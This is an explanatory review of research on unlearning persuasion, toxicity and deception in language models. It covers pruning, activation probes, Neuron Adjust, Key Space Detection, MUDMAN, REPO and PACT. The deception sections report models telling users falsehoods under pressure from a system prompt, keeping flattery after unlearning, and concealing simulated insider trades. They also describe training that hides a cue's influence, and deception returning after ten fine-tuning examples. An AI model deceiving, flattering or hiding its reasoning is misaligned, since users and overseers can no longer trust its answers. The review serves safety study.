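The first two rows are simple tasks, with one control bit on, and the last two are composite tasks. A network could answer the third row by computing the parity of all six digits at once, or by combining the answers to the first two rows, because the parity of 0 and 1 is 1. Combining answers matters more for longer strings, since learning parity directly becomes exponentially harder as the number of digits grows.

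In the main experiment, each simple task used four of 64 task bits. The composite task combined four simple ones, so its answer depended on 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the simple tasks and the composite one, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 networks learned the composite task. Another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone all failed to learn it, although they saw at least as many composite examples. The first layer of neurons probably learns the simple tasks, and the second combines their answers. Of 40 networks with only one such layer, 19 learned the composite task, and they learned it much more slowly.

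Persuasion may be a composite skill in this sense, built from abilities such as recalling relevant facts and judging what a reader already believes. If so, removing those simpler abilities would also damage many other skills. Removing only the model's way of combining them would leave them intact, so a little training on persuasive text might teach the model to combine them again. Michaud and colleagues did not run that experiment. They also warn that their task is contrived and that real tasks may not show such strong effects.

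### Whether two skills use the same neurons

The same researchers then tried to delete a skill by pruning. They trained networks on six simple tasks, numbered 0 to 5, and two composite ones. Composite A combined tasks 0, 1 and 2, and composite B combined tasks 3, 4 and 5. The two composites shared no task bits, so nothing in the data favored using the same neurons for both.

The aim was to keep A and lose B. For each neuron g, the researchers calculated a score from examples of A:

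s_g = | average loss with the neuron − average loss without it |

They removed the neurons with the lowest scores first. If each skill had its own neurons, this would have removed the neurons for B and left those for A.

After pruning, the researchers trained the networks for another 1,000 steps, too few to learn a composite task from nothing, so any recovery meant that part of the mechanism had survived. They pruned as many neurons as they could while still being able to recover A, and often they could partly recover B as well. This is entanglement, where a wanted and an unwanted ability use the same weights. Some neurons mattered for tasks in both families. The amount of entanglement depended heavily on the random seed, and in some networks the same procedure removed B permanently.

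Michaud and colleagues got a cleaner result by preparing the networks before pruning. They trained them for 10,000 more steps on A alone and added λR to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and

R = sum over all neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

This penalty, known as the group lasso, pushes a neuron's weights towards zero with the same force however small they are. A neuron that contributes nothing to A therefore shrinks until it has no effect. After this training, the researchers could prune more neurons without losing A and could not recover B at any level of pruning.

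Entanglement in these networks was therefore not permanent. However, the procedure keeps one skill and discards everything else. To unlearn only persuasion, the extra training would need examples of everything else a language model should still do. Assembling them would be about as hard as assembling the training data for an oracle model.

Michaud and colleagues also pruned a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, while trying to keep its ability to predict Python code. Removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python worked better at first than removing parts at random, but the difference disappeared after further training on Python. The model therefore seems to have no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that this method could find. The method relied on a quick estimate of each part's importance. For neurons, this estimate matched the measured effect fairly well (a correlation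 of 0.80 on a logarithmic scale), but the correlation was only 0.05 for the dimensions of the main channel that carries information between layers, which the researchers also pruned. The experiment shows how hard it is to find a skill, but it provides little evidence about removing one because the researchers did not test what the pruned models had lost outside Python.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests how entanglement affects unlearning by varying only the model and keeping the data and unlearning algorithms the same. Under all three algorithms, less entangled models gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retaining. How well persuasion can be unlearned may therefore depend partly on how the developer trained the model. Nobody seems to have measured how entangled persuading and explaining are in any language model.

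### Reading persuasion from a model's activations

Language models do represent some information about persuasion in a form that a simple classifier can read. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, gave Llama-3.2-3B transcripts in which one party tried to persuade another, and trained linear probes on its activations. If h is the list of activations at one layer, a probe calculates

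probabilities = softmax(W h + b)

Training sets each probe's weights W and biases b, and softmax converts its outputs into probabilities. One probe predicted whether the persuasion had succeeded. Another predicted whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility, and five more estimated the listener's personality traits. The researchers trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o, with only about 100 examples of each category.

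The outcome probe worked well on new conversations. In a separate set of AI-written dialogues, it perfectly distinguished successful persuasion from failed persuasion by the second-to-last turn. In conversations where real people asked others to give to charity, it was most accurate around the middle, when people usually said whether they would donate. The strategy probe found that credibility was the most common appeal in the charity conversations, which agrees with earlier research on the same data. Labelling strategy is a matter of judgement, though, and GPT-4 and a human annotator reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.33.

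Deleting the pattern a probe detects would not necessarily remove persuasion from a model. The pattern accompanies a label, but the model may not use it when it writes. The pattern may also reflect something other than persuasion. In one failed appeal for a donation, the probe's estimate of success rose when the two people exchanged friendly goodbyes, which suggests that it was partly detecting a pleasant tone.

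The probed model also wrote none of the conversations, and recognising an emotional appeal in someone else's message is a different ability from making one. Much of the evidence about the outcome was in the listener's replies, which a model writing a campaign letter does not have.

To find out whether a component matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes, which Jaipersaud and colleagues did not do. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) reports such experiments on the reverse situation, in which persuasive text makes a model switch from a correct answer to a wrong one in a multiple-choice test. The switch depended mainly on a few attention heads, which are components that move information between places in the text. Some heads in early layers picked up persuasive keywords, which led heads in the middle layers to copy the wrong option. When the researchers changed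 which option the middle-layer heads attended to, the model's answer changed too.

That is much stronger evidence than a probe can provide, and it shows that at least one behaviour related to persuasion has a compact mechanism. But copying one of several printed options is far simpler than composing an argument. So far, directions associated with persuading others have not given reliable control over persuasion. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), pushing a model's activations along such a direction slightly raised persuasion attempts in some categories and lowered them in most.

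### Selective pruning of programming ability

Selective pruning, which Pochinkov and Schoots introduced in *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), was an early attempt to remove a broad skill from language models. They chose programming because it is a powerful skill with good datasets and carries little risk in research. Their method gives each neuron n a score:

score(n) = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

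Importance is usually the neuron's average absolute activation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6, while one with 0.6 on both scores about 1. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring 2 per cent of neurons, recalculated the scores and repeated the process. Recalculating helps because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

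The method was selective, but it still substantially reduced accuracy on general text. In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model tested, reducing accuracy at predicting code by about 80 per cent also reduced accuracy on general text by 20 per cent. A milder version reduced accuracy on code by about 35 per cent and on general text by 5 per cent. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. Persuasive prose probably overlaps with explanatory prose even more than Python does with other code, so pruning persuasion would probably do more damage for the same amount of forgetting.

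Skills were less separable in the Pythia models than in the other model families. Pythia was also the only language-model family in the comparison trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout makes neurons more specialised, although they had expected it to spread each skill more widely.

Pochinkov and Schoots expected their method to be useful for removing harmful skills such as manipulation, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines as a kind of persuasion that undermines honesty, transparency and people's autonomy. But they acknowledged that pruning works only when a dataset neatly captures the skill. They thought their method was more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it, but they did not test this by retraining the pruned models, because of the cost.

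### Neuron Adjust and Key Space Detection

Deleting neurons can do a lot of harm when each has several uses. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) examined two neurons in the small model Gemma-2b that responded strongly to programming keywords, and found that both also responded to numbers. When they used selective pruning to remove programming and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense after losing only 0.01 per cent of their neurons. Li, Sun and Weng proposed two methods that delete nothing and require no training.

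The first, Neuron Adjust, changes activations while the model is running. To set it up, the researchers run the model on the forget set and record the mean μ_f and standard deviation σ_f of each neuron's input signal, the value that determines how strongly it activates. They do the same with the retain set to get μ_r and σ_r. When the model later answers a question and a neuron's signal is v, the method compares p_f, the likelihood of v under a normal distribution fitted to the forget set, with p_r, its likelihood under the one for the retain set. If v fits the retain set at least as well, it stays the same. Otherwise, with probability p_f/(p_f + p_r), the method replaces it with

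v′ = μ_r − σ_r · (v − μ_f)/σ_f

The fraction is the number of standard deviations between v and the forget mean, and the new value lies the same number from the retain mean, on the opposite side. For example, a neuron's signal might average 2 on code and 0 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. A signal of 1.5 is more typical of code, so the method replaces it with 0.5 about 73 per cent of the time. In the tests on mathematics and programming, the researchers adjusted at most 3 per cent of neurons, choosing those whose averages differed most.

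Their other method, Key Space Detection, looks at all the neurons in a layer together. Their activations form a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. Questions that call on the same skill tend to produce points that lie close together. The method draws a box around the points for the forget set, which contains any point v where

μ_i − α·σ_i < v_i < μ_i + α·σ_i for every neuron i

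Here μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of neuron i on the forget set, and α sets the size of the box. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box with α = 15 contained nearly all the mathematics questions, and no programming questions fell inside until α passed 20. If a new query falls inside the box, the system stops the model and returns the message "Your query is not valid."

For most of the skills tested, Key Space Detection reduced performance on the target skill by more than 80 per cent, and on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10 per cent. The table gives Llama-3-70B's percentage of correct answers before and after the researchers blocked mathematics and programming together.

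| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.5 | 8.1 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 61.1 | 0.5 |
| MBPP+ (the same skill, with stricter checks) | 51.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.9 | 64.8 |

Li, Sun and Weng also tried to remove reading comprehension in each of seven languages, one at a time. Neuron Adjust worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi. Removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also caused a significant loss in at least one other language, which suggests that the model uses some of the same neurons for several languages. Key Space Detection did less damage to the other languages and still removed most of the targets. With either method, MMLU scores fell by less than 5 per cent.

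Key Space Detection resembles refusal much more than erasure. A model that replies "Your query is not valid." to a programming question scores zero on it, whether or not it could have written the program. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026), which tests whether models can unlearn narratives, instead counts refusal to answer as a failure. Key Space Detection leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the check and recover the whole skill with no retraining. Neuron Adjust has the same weakness because it is also added to an intact model.

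The tests may also overstate the box's reliability, because the test questions came from the same datasets as the questions used to define it. MBPP+ runs each program against 35 times as many test cases as MBPP, which catches more faulty programs but doesn't show whether an unusually worded request would fall outside the box. A request falls outside if even one neuron, out of thousands, is outside its range.

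For persuasion, rewording the request would be an easy way round this. A request for a speech against a new bypass might fall inside the box, but a request for the best evidence that the bypass will increase traffic would look like a request for information, and the answer might persuade people just as well. In the experiment on conspiracy beliefs, GPT-4 was about as persuasive when instructed only to inform.

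Other researchers have produced similar test scores by changing the weights. In *Reveal and Release* (2025), the model wrote its own answers to MBPP problems, which became the forget set, and school mathematics was the retain set. Afterwards the model solved none of the MBPP+ problems on its first attempt, but it could still do mathematics. Another method in the same test, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, slightly improved the model's programming. The score of zero does not show how quickly the skill would return. Having the model write its own forget set would suit persuasion, since a model can write persuasive letters on many subjects.

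### MUDMAN and the unlearning of Python

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, designed their method to slow that return. They judged each version by how badly a model did on the forget set after a fixed amount of retraining, and rejected versions that hurt performance on the retain set too much. In their experiments on skills, the forget set was Python functions and the retain set was Wikipedia text. They removed comments and other explanatory text from the functions so that the model would not unlearn English along with Python. The three models had about 14 million, 135 million and 1 billion weights.

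MUDMAN stands for Meta-Unlearning with Disruption Masking and Normalization. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Calculate the retain gradient, which shows how a change in each weight would affect predictions of Wikipedia text. Add it to a running average and use that average to improve the model slightly.
2. Train a copy of the model, the adversary, to predict Python better.
3. Use the adversary to calculate the unlearning gradient, which shows how to change each weight to make Python predictions worse.
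4. Scale the unlearning gradient to a fixed overall size.
5. Discard the part of it that belongs to any weight where its sign differs from that of the average retain gradient, and apply the rest to the main model.

The second and third steps are the meta-learning. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning soon deactivates the mechanism for a skill without erasing it. Gradients then no longer show which weights are involved, so further unlearning doesn't remove the mechanism, but retraining can reactivate it. The mechanism is active again in the adversary, so gradients there still show which weights are involved. The researchers periodically replace the adversary with a fresh copy of the main model.

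The last step is Disruption Masking, the remedy from the LessWrong post on selectivity, which blocks changes where the unlearning and retain gradients have opposite signs. The signs agreed about half the time, as they would by chance, so the mask blocked about half the possible changes at each step, even for Python and encyclopaedia text. For persuasion, the share blocked would depend heavily on how much explanatory and descriptive writing was in the retain set.

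Unlearning gradients become very small late in training, which slows the process. Scaling the gradient solves this problem. In a test on the smallest model, the researchers applied 600 passes of unlearning and then 300 of relearning. The final loss on Python was 8.51 with scaling and 4.80 without it. This means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 5,000 with scaling, compared with about 1 in 120 without it.

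Overall, MUDMAN did 40 per cent better than TAR, an earlier method that also uses meta-learning. Sondej and colleagues left out TAR's first stage, which adds noise to the model's internal representations, to compare the main algorithms on equal terms. Disruption Masking was responsible for most of the improvement. Removing meta-learning or scaling made little difference in some of the tests.

The evidence is limited in ways that matter for persuasion, because the models were tiny and the retraining lasted a few hundred passes at most. Loss on Python text is also an indirect measure of programming skill, since it measures how well the model predicts existing code, not whether it can write code that works. The smallest model could hardly have written a useful program even before unlearning. The researchers leave open whether MUDMAN removes a skill or only makes it harder to recover.

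They also tried, without success, to delete the neurons that were most active on Python and least active on the retain set, much as in selective pruning. Deleting individual weights worked far better, and training with gradients worked better still. A skill such as programming seems to be stored at a finer scale than whole neurons. In a separate experiment, they had partial success in unlearning a tendency to give cruel answers to questions about animals. Meta-learning did not help there, and the researchers wonder whether such tendencies are shallower than skills. If so, a model's propensity to persuade might be easier to unlearn than its skill at persuading.

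Newer methods are designed to be even more selective. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes deletion as too coarse, because a single element of a network can take part in several representations. CIR identifies patterns of activity common to many training texts and removes them from the unlearning update, on the assumption that they are irrelevant to the target. The remaining update should then be specific to the target material. *RepSelect* (2026) presents a related method. In one of its experiments, unlearning through the most prominent shared patterns had a larger effect at first but was less robust to retraining.

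CIR suits removing a rare fact about a virus. But persuasion appears in so many kinds of text that its patterns may be among the common ones, which CIR might treat as irrelevant and leave in place.

### How persuasive prose differs from code and foreign languages

Code and foreign languages are convenient targets for unlearning because they are easy to identify. Python has keywords, brackets and indentation, and Hindi has its own script. A program can sort such text into forget and retain sets almost without error, and the model's activations differ between the two sets within the first few words. Sondej and colleagues could separate Python from English within a single file because Python marks where comments begin. A letter like the one to a neighbour about voting has no comparable markers for its persuasive part.

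Computers can also score these skills automatically. MBPP runs each program and checks the output, and the language tests compare each answer with a known one. Researchers rely on automatic scoring both to develop a method and to test the final result. For the largest model in the MUDMAN experiments, each search for good settings took 500 trials, and each comparison between methods took five searches. Detecting a 5-point change in persuasive effect takes about 392 people in each group, so scoring 500 trials this way would take about 196,000 people for a single search.

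A computer can measure some features of persuasive language, which might provide a cheaper guide. *Persuasion Index* (2026) describes a set of such features, and a model based on them predicted persuasion-related outcomes about as well as some less transparent language models. But the paper also found that the language that persuades varies between topics and datasets. It suggests that the effect of engaging language probably depends on the audience's existing attitudes, the medium and the context as well as the text. If a developer made a model unlearn these features, its score would fall, but people might still find its arguments convincing.

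Existing methods would probably work best on a recognisable genre, such as fundraising emails, which have stock phrases and a standard layout. A model could lose the ability to write those and still write three plain sentences that persuade a neighbour to vote.

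## Experiments that unlearn toxic and deceptive behaviour

Toxic language and deception are closer to persuasion than Python is, because both are ways of using language and neither is tied to a single subject. Experiments published in 2026 reduced both, though standard unlearning methods often did poorly and researchers had to design new ones for each behaviour. The work on deception is the most relevant to persuasion. It made two models much less likely to mislead their users without removing their knowledge, and apparently left their ability to argue an assigned side intact, but ten deceptive examples then brought most of the deception back.

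### A separate toxicity direction for each layer

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tested unlearning on four openly available models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They first used a loss like RMU's, which pushes a model's activations on the text to be forgotten towards one random direction, and it reduced toxicity by only 2–3 per cent. A loss they designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24 per cent, depending on the model.

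To build this loss, they ran labelled texts through the original model and trained a linear probe at each of nine layers to tell toxic text from harmless text. The weights of the probe at layer i form a list, w_i, which gives the direction that best separates the two kinds of text at that layer. If h_i is the model's activations at layer i on the last token of a toxic text, then

L_forget = average over toxic texts of the sum over nine layers of (h_i · w_i)²

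The product h_i · w_i is zero when the activations are orthogonal (at right angles) to the toxicity direction, so the probe gets no signal from them. Squaring the product makes zero the lowest possible loss. Without the square, training could keep lowering the loss by pushing the activations further in the opposite direction.

The method needs nine directions because the model represents toxicity differently at different depths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated), though those for late layers were more alike. Changing only one or two layers of that model left toxicity near its original level. Changing three or more usually reduced it more, but the choice of layers mattered nearly as much as the number.

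Atil and colleagues combined forgetting and retention in one score:

score = (1 − toxicity) × (MMLU accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

The second factor is zero for a model that does no better than guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. A higher score is better.

| Model | Original | RMU | Nine-layer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
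| Olmo3-7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The nine-layer loss did best on every model, but on three of the four it beat the original by only 0.02 or 0.03. RMU was never better than no unlearning. Training also failed to make the activations orthogonal everywhere. In Qwen2.5-7B, the loss at some late layers rose above 80.

Atil and colleagues report no relearning test, so their results cannot show whether the method removed toxicity or suppressed it. They cite earlier work in which a model trained on preferred answers learned to bypass the parts of its network that promote toxic words, but did not lose them. Their own method could have done something similar.

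Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tested whether models relearn toxic behaviour after unlearning it with a method called REPO. REPO trains on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one toxic and one harmless. A small classifier learns to predict, from the model's activations on each token, whether the token came from the toxic or the harmless continuation, while the model learns to make those predictions fail. A retain loss keeps the model's predictions on the harmless continuations close to the original model's.

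The table shows the toxicity of each model's output, on a scale from 0 to 1, immediately after unlearning and after further training on ten toxic examples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour the harmless continuation over the toxic one.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium (originally 0.513) | Gemma-2B (originally 0.486) |
|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 → 0.294 | 0.215 → 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 → 0.357 | 0.244 → 0.304 |
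| NPO | 0.230 → 0.377 | 0.439 → 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 → 0.463 | 0.356 → 0.579 |

REPO had the lowest toxicity at the start and at the end, though on GPT-2 Medium the ten examples still reversed more than a quarter of its improvement. RMU was again weak, and on Gemma-2B it ended with higher toxicity than the original model, so the examples probably added some new toxicity as well as restoring the old.

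REPO resembles the pairing of persuasive and neutral texts that might suit persuasion, but it benefits from the fact that toxicity, unlike persuasion, is often concentrated in a few words. REPO's changes fell almost entirely on those words. When Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues averaged the activations over stretches of text before giving them to the classifier, the changes spread out and the trade-off between forgetting and general ability got worse. A method that works token by token would have little to change in the letter to a neighbour about voting.

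### The same question with and without pressure

Deception can't be identified by its vocabulary either. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) defines a statement as deceptive if the model asserts it without holding it to be true. In practice, the paper compares the model's answer under pressure with its answer to the same question without pressure.

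The researchers tested QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 (R1 below), both of which write out their reasoning before they answer. When asked which Australian town Japanese aircraft bombed in February 1942, R1 correctly answered Darwin. They then added a system prompt (the instructions that a company places before a conversation) that made agreeing with the user the model's main objective. When the user guessed Sydney, R1 replied that Sydney was right.

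Tang and Khanna wanted to remove the link between the pressure and the false answer. Unlearning facts about the bombing would have made the problem worse, since R1 needs those facts to answer honestly. Each item in their contrastive forget set therefore contains a question, a context with pressure, a neutral context, and the model's response in each context. An automatic filter kept an item about a user's mistaken belief only if the model answered correctly in the neutral context and agreed with the mistake under pressure. It kept 17.6 per cent of 7,268 candidates for R1 and 36.5 per cent for QwQ.

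A smaller set came from MASK, an honesty benchmark that pressures models to misstate facts. In one item, the model plays a public relations representative for the drugmaker Purdue Pharma, and a journalist asks whether the company misled doctors about OxyContin. The researchers trained each version of each model on up to 500 items from the two sets.

Another language model, Claude, then judged whether answers to new questions were deceptive. It did not count a false answer as deception if the model also gave that answer without pressure, because this was an honest mistake. Before unlearning, R1 deceived the user on 50.4 per cent of 120 test questions and QwQ on 66.6 per cent of 286. The true rates were probably higher, because the automatic search that selected answers for judging missed some deceptive ones.

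### Why NPO leaves deception in place

NPO lowers the probability of the deceptive response without specifying what should replace it. After NPO, R1 still deceived the user on 25.0 per cent of the questions. QwQ's rate fell to 2.5 per cent, but often only because it dropped the false claim and kept the flattery. Of 25 suspect answers that the judge examined, 20 did this, including one that told the user their intuition was "*so close* to the truth". QwQ answered correctly only 22 per cent of the time under pressure, compared with 73 per cent without it.

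The settings explain part of this failure. NPO's multiplier, 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ), shrinks as a response becomes less probable than it was originally. The deceptive responses were about 500 tokens long, so lowering the probability of every token by just 15 per cent divides the probability of the whole response by about e⁸⁰. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is then roughly 0.0007, and NPO barely changes the model on that example. In these experiments, the NPO loss was close to zero by step 50 of 500, so the model spent the remaining 450 steps training almost entirely on the retain set.

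Tang and Khanna therefore also tried measuring the change in probability per token, with several values of β. The best setting for QwQ reduced deception to 0.3 per cent and raised accuracy under pressure to 54 per cent. With the same setting, R1 wrote fluent text about correcting its earlier corrections but didn't answer the questions. According to them, NPO moves probability away from the deceptive response, and where that probability goes depends on the model.

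Negative examples alone worked better in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, which reduced how often models reproduced a target narrative. It used only the models' own undesirable answers as forget examples, with no replacement answers. The method relied on choosing among versions of the model saved during training, and the paper treats that choice as part of the unlearning problem. To unlearn persuasion this way, a developer would need a reliable test of persuasive effect for each saved version, which is harder to arrange than a test for one narrative.

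### Context blindness

Another option is to give the model a replacement. Tang and Khanna took the reasoning and answer that each model had produced without pressure and trained it to produce them under pressure:

L = −(average of log p(neutral reasoning and answer | question with pressure))

They call this counterfactual distillation. It is a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without an irrelevant cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applied consistency training to both problems in its title. Counterfactual distillation cut judged deception to 2.5 per cent on R1 and 0.7 per cent on QwQ, while scores on school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU) barely changed.

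However, the models had also stopped following many of the instructions in their system prompts. Of 30 secrets they were instructed to keep, such as a planned surprise, the original R1 kept 28 and the original QwQ kept 27, but after distillation each kept only 2. When a model was given the role of a friend who knew about the surprise, it often replied like an outside assistant and mentioned the surprise as one possibility. QwQ followed an instruction to write without commas every time before distillation, but only 20 per cent of the time afterwards.

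The training target caused this. A model answering a plain question has no reason to mention pressure in its reasoning, so training it to reproduce that reasoning under pressure taught it to reason as if the system prompt were not there, and it then ignored harmless instructions too. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. GSM8K and MMLU could not detect it because their questions come without a system prompt.

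*Consistency training* can also hide the influence of a cue. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), models trained to respond to prompts with a biasing cue as they would without it mentioned the cue less often when it still changed their answer. The paper's alternative, which mostly avoided this problem, rewards a model for giving the suggested answer equally often with and without the cue, and does not constrain how it words its reasoning.

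If a developer trained a model to answer requests for persuasion with its ordinary informative text, the model might likewise learn to ignore part of the request. It could then stop following other instructions about tone or audience while its scores on mathematics and general knowledge stayed the same.

### PACT: registering the pressure and answering honestly

Tang and Khanna's own method, pressure-aware counterfactual training (PACT), has two parts. The first trains the model to answer honestly while acknowledging the pressure. It keeps the neutral reasoning and answer as the training target, but adds a short passage at the start of the reasoning. In the Darwin example, the model would learn to write that the system prompt asks for agreement and that the user suggested Sydney, and then that it will work out the answer on its merits.

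The second part is a retain set of 390 harmless system prompts, which set formatting rules, give the model a persona or ask it to keep a secret. The targets are the original model's own responses to them, so the model only has to go on doing what it did before. The full loss is

L_PACT = L_aware + λ · L_retain

where L_aware is the loss on the extended targets and λ is 1. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for R1 and the second for QwQ.

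| Measure | Original | NPO | Distillation | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged deception (%) | 50.4 / 66.6 | 25.0 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 0.7 | 2.5 / 1.0 |
| Secrets kept, of 30 | 28 / 27 | 25 / 18 | 2 / 2 | 25 / 28 |
| System-prompt instructions followed (%) | 82.4 / 94.2 | 82.6 / 96.6 | 54.8 / 74.8 | 81.4 / 93.6 |
| Reasoning that mentions the user (%) | 91 / 100 | 76 / 100 | 14 / 34 | 98 / 99 |
| Change in GSM8K (points) | – | +0.7 / −0.3 | −0.6 / +4.0 | 0.0 / −3.7 |
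| Change in MMLU (points) | – | +0.7 / +3.0 | +1.0 / +0.7 | −0.3 / −0.7 |

PACT removed about as much deception as distillation did and kept the models' use of their system prompts close to the original level. The changes in GSM8K scores are probably noise, because two runs of the same unmodified QwQ with slightly different hardware settings differed by 5.4 points.

Neither part of PACT was enough by itself. With the extended targets and no retain set, both models mentioned the pressure in nearly all their reasoning, but R1 kept only 6 secrets and QwQ only 9. Naming a harmful instruction in the reasoning evidently doesn't teach a model to keep following harmless ones. With the retain set and ordinary neutral targets, R1 kept 24 secrets and QwQ kept 26, but their reasoning mentioned the user only 15 and 40 per cent of the time, respectively.

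PACT had one lasting side effect. When a user suggested the correct answer to a question that the models could not answer alone, the original R1 agreed 81 per cent of the time and the original QwQ 82 per cent. After PACT, they agreed 25 and 30 per cent of the time. The models could not tell good suggestions from bad ones on such questions, and they had also become much less likely to accept a false one. Tang and Khanna regard this as a change of policy that users may or may not want.

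The same drawback appears in other models. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, applied four kinds of consistency training to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. On multiple-choice questions, the training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. Using training targets that took account of whether the hint was right mostly weakened the whole effect. The training also worked much less well when the researchers moved the hint from before the answer options to after them, with the partial exception of one method on Llama. A model that unlearns a response to one kind of prompt may therefore still give that response when the prompt is rearranged.

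Tang and Khanna found that the effects of distillation transferred more widely, but they did not run these tests on PACT. When the system prompt was removed, distillation cut R1's rate of endorsing users' mistakes from 16.9 to 3.9 per cent and QwQ's from 8.8 per cent to zero. On new MASK items in which a persona pressures the model to misstate a fact, lying about halved, from 35 to 18 per cent on R1 and from 44 to 21 per cent on QwQ. In a simulated stock-trading task, distillation made illegal insider trades less common, but the models concealed the trades they did make as often as before. Most of the evidence concerns agreement with a user's mistake under a single kind of instruction, and no human judges checked the deception rates.

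### Ten deceptive examples and a hundred honest ones

Tang and Khanna next trained the unlearned models a little more, as anyone who had downloaded the weights could do. The figures below come from an automatic search for the false claim in any of three answers to each question, so they are slightly higher than the judged rates.

| Model and further training | R1 (%) | QwQ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, none | 63.1 | 71.1 |
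| PACT, none | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| PACT, 10 deceptive examples from the forget set | 78.6 | 59.3 |
| PACT, 10 deceptive examples on new questions | 77.7 | 71.8 |
| Distillation, none | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Distillation, 10 deceptive examples from the forget set | 82.5 | 65.2 |
| Distillation, 100 honest examples | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Ten examples restored most of the deception in QwQ and raised R1's deception rate above its original level. The attacker did not need the forget set, since examples on new questions worked at least as well on QwQ and about as well on R1. Further training on honest answers to related questions hardly changed the distilled models.

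The researchers also trained the original models on the same ten examples from the forget set, to see how fast they would learn deception without any earlier unlearning. After this training, R1 deceived the user on 31 per cent of the questions on which it had not done so before, and QwQ on 44 per cent. Deception therefore returned to the unlearned models faster than it spread in the original ones, as one would expect if unlearning had suppressed it. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, however, because the original models may have been harder to sway on the questions where they had stayed honest.

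Measurements inside the models also suggest suppression. Tang and Khanna trained probes to tell pressured contexts from neutral ones, and after distillation the probes were still 93 to 99 per cent accurate, compared with 99 per cent before. The main change came late in the network. At layer 56, the average activation along the direction associated with pressure moved from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in R1. The unlearned models still detected the pressure but then shifted the activation in the opposite direction, and a few training steps could cancel that shift.

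Gupta and colleagues found a similar result in their smaller models by intervening on the network. They knew which few attention heads carried a hint's influence to the answer. Consistency training reduced that influence, but the same heads still carried it. After training, resetting those heads to their values without the hint corrected 60 to 91 per cent of the remaining hint-induced errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 per cent.

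To try to make the unlearning last, Tang and Khanna simulated 16 steps of an attacker's retraining at each step of training. They then calculated which changes would make the attacked model honest again and applied those changes to the model as it was before the simulated attack. This approach follows TAR, the earlier method that Sondej and colleagues compared with MUDMAN, and each training step required about ten times as much computation.

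The hardened models resisted the attack that the researchers had simulated. After training on ten deceptive examples from the forget set, the search found the false claim on 10.7 per cent of questions for R1 and 4.0 per cent for QwQ. With 25 examples, QwQ returned to 85.7 per cent, while R1 was at 24.3 per cent and reached 67.0 per cent after 50. Tripling the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, overcame the defence with only ten examples, raising deception to 49.5 per cent on R1 and 72.9 per cent on QwQ.

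Hardening also made context blindness worse. The models followed fewer system-prompt instructions than they did after distillation on the same training data, with the share falling from 64.2 to 45.0 per cent on R1 and from 89.4 to 70.6 per cent on QwQ. On secret-keeping, R1 improved from 5 secrets to 12, but QwQ dropped from 20 to 2. Combining hardening with PACT might avoid some of this damage, but the researchers did not try it.

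### How far deception resembles persuasion

PACT could be adapted most easily to persuasion that the user did not ask for. Suppose a pension company gives its assistant a system prompt that rewards it for getting customers to switch funds, and a customer asks what a transfer costs. The assistant might list the fees and then praise the company's own fund, whereas without the prompt it might list only the fees. The two responses would make a contrastive item like those Tang and Khanna used, and the retain set could contain the company's legitimate instructions, such as discussing only pensions.

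This would reduce the model's propensity to persuade. Choosing the items would take more judgement than it did for deception, because a program can search an answer for "Sydney" but cannot as easily tell helpful advice from steering. A model judge could make many of these judgements.

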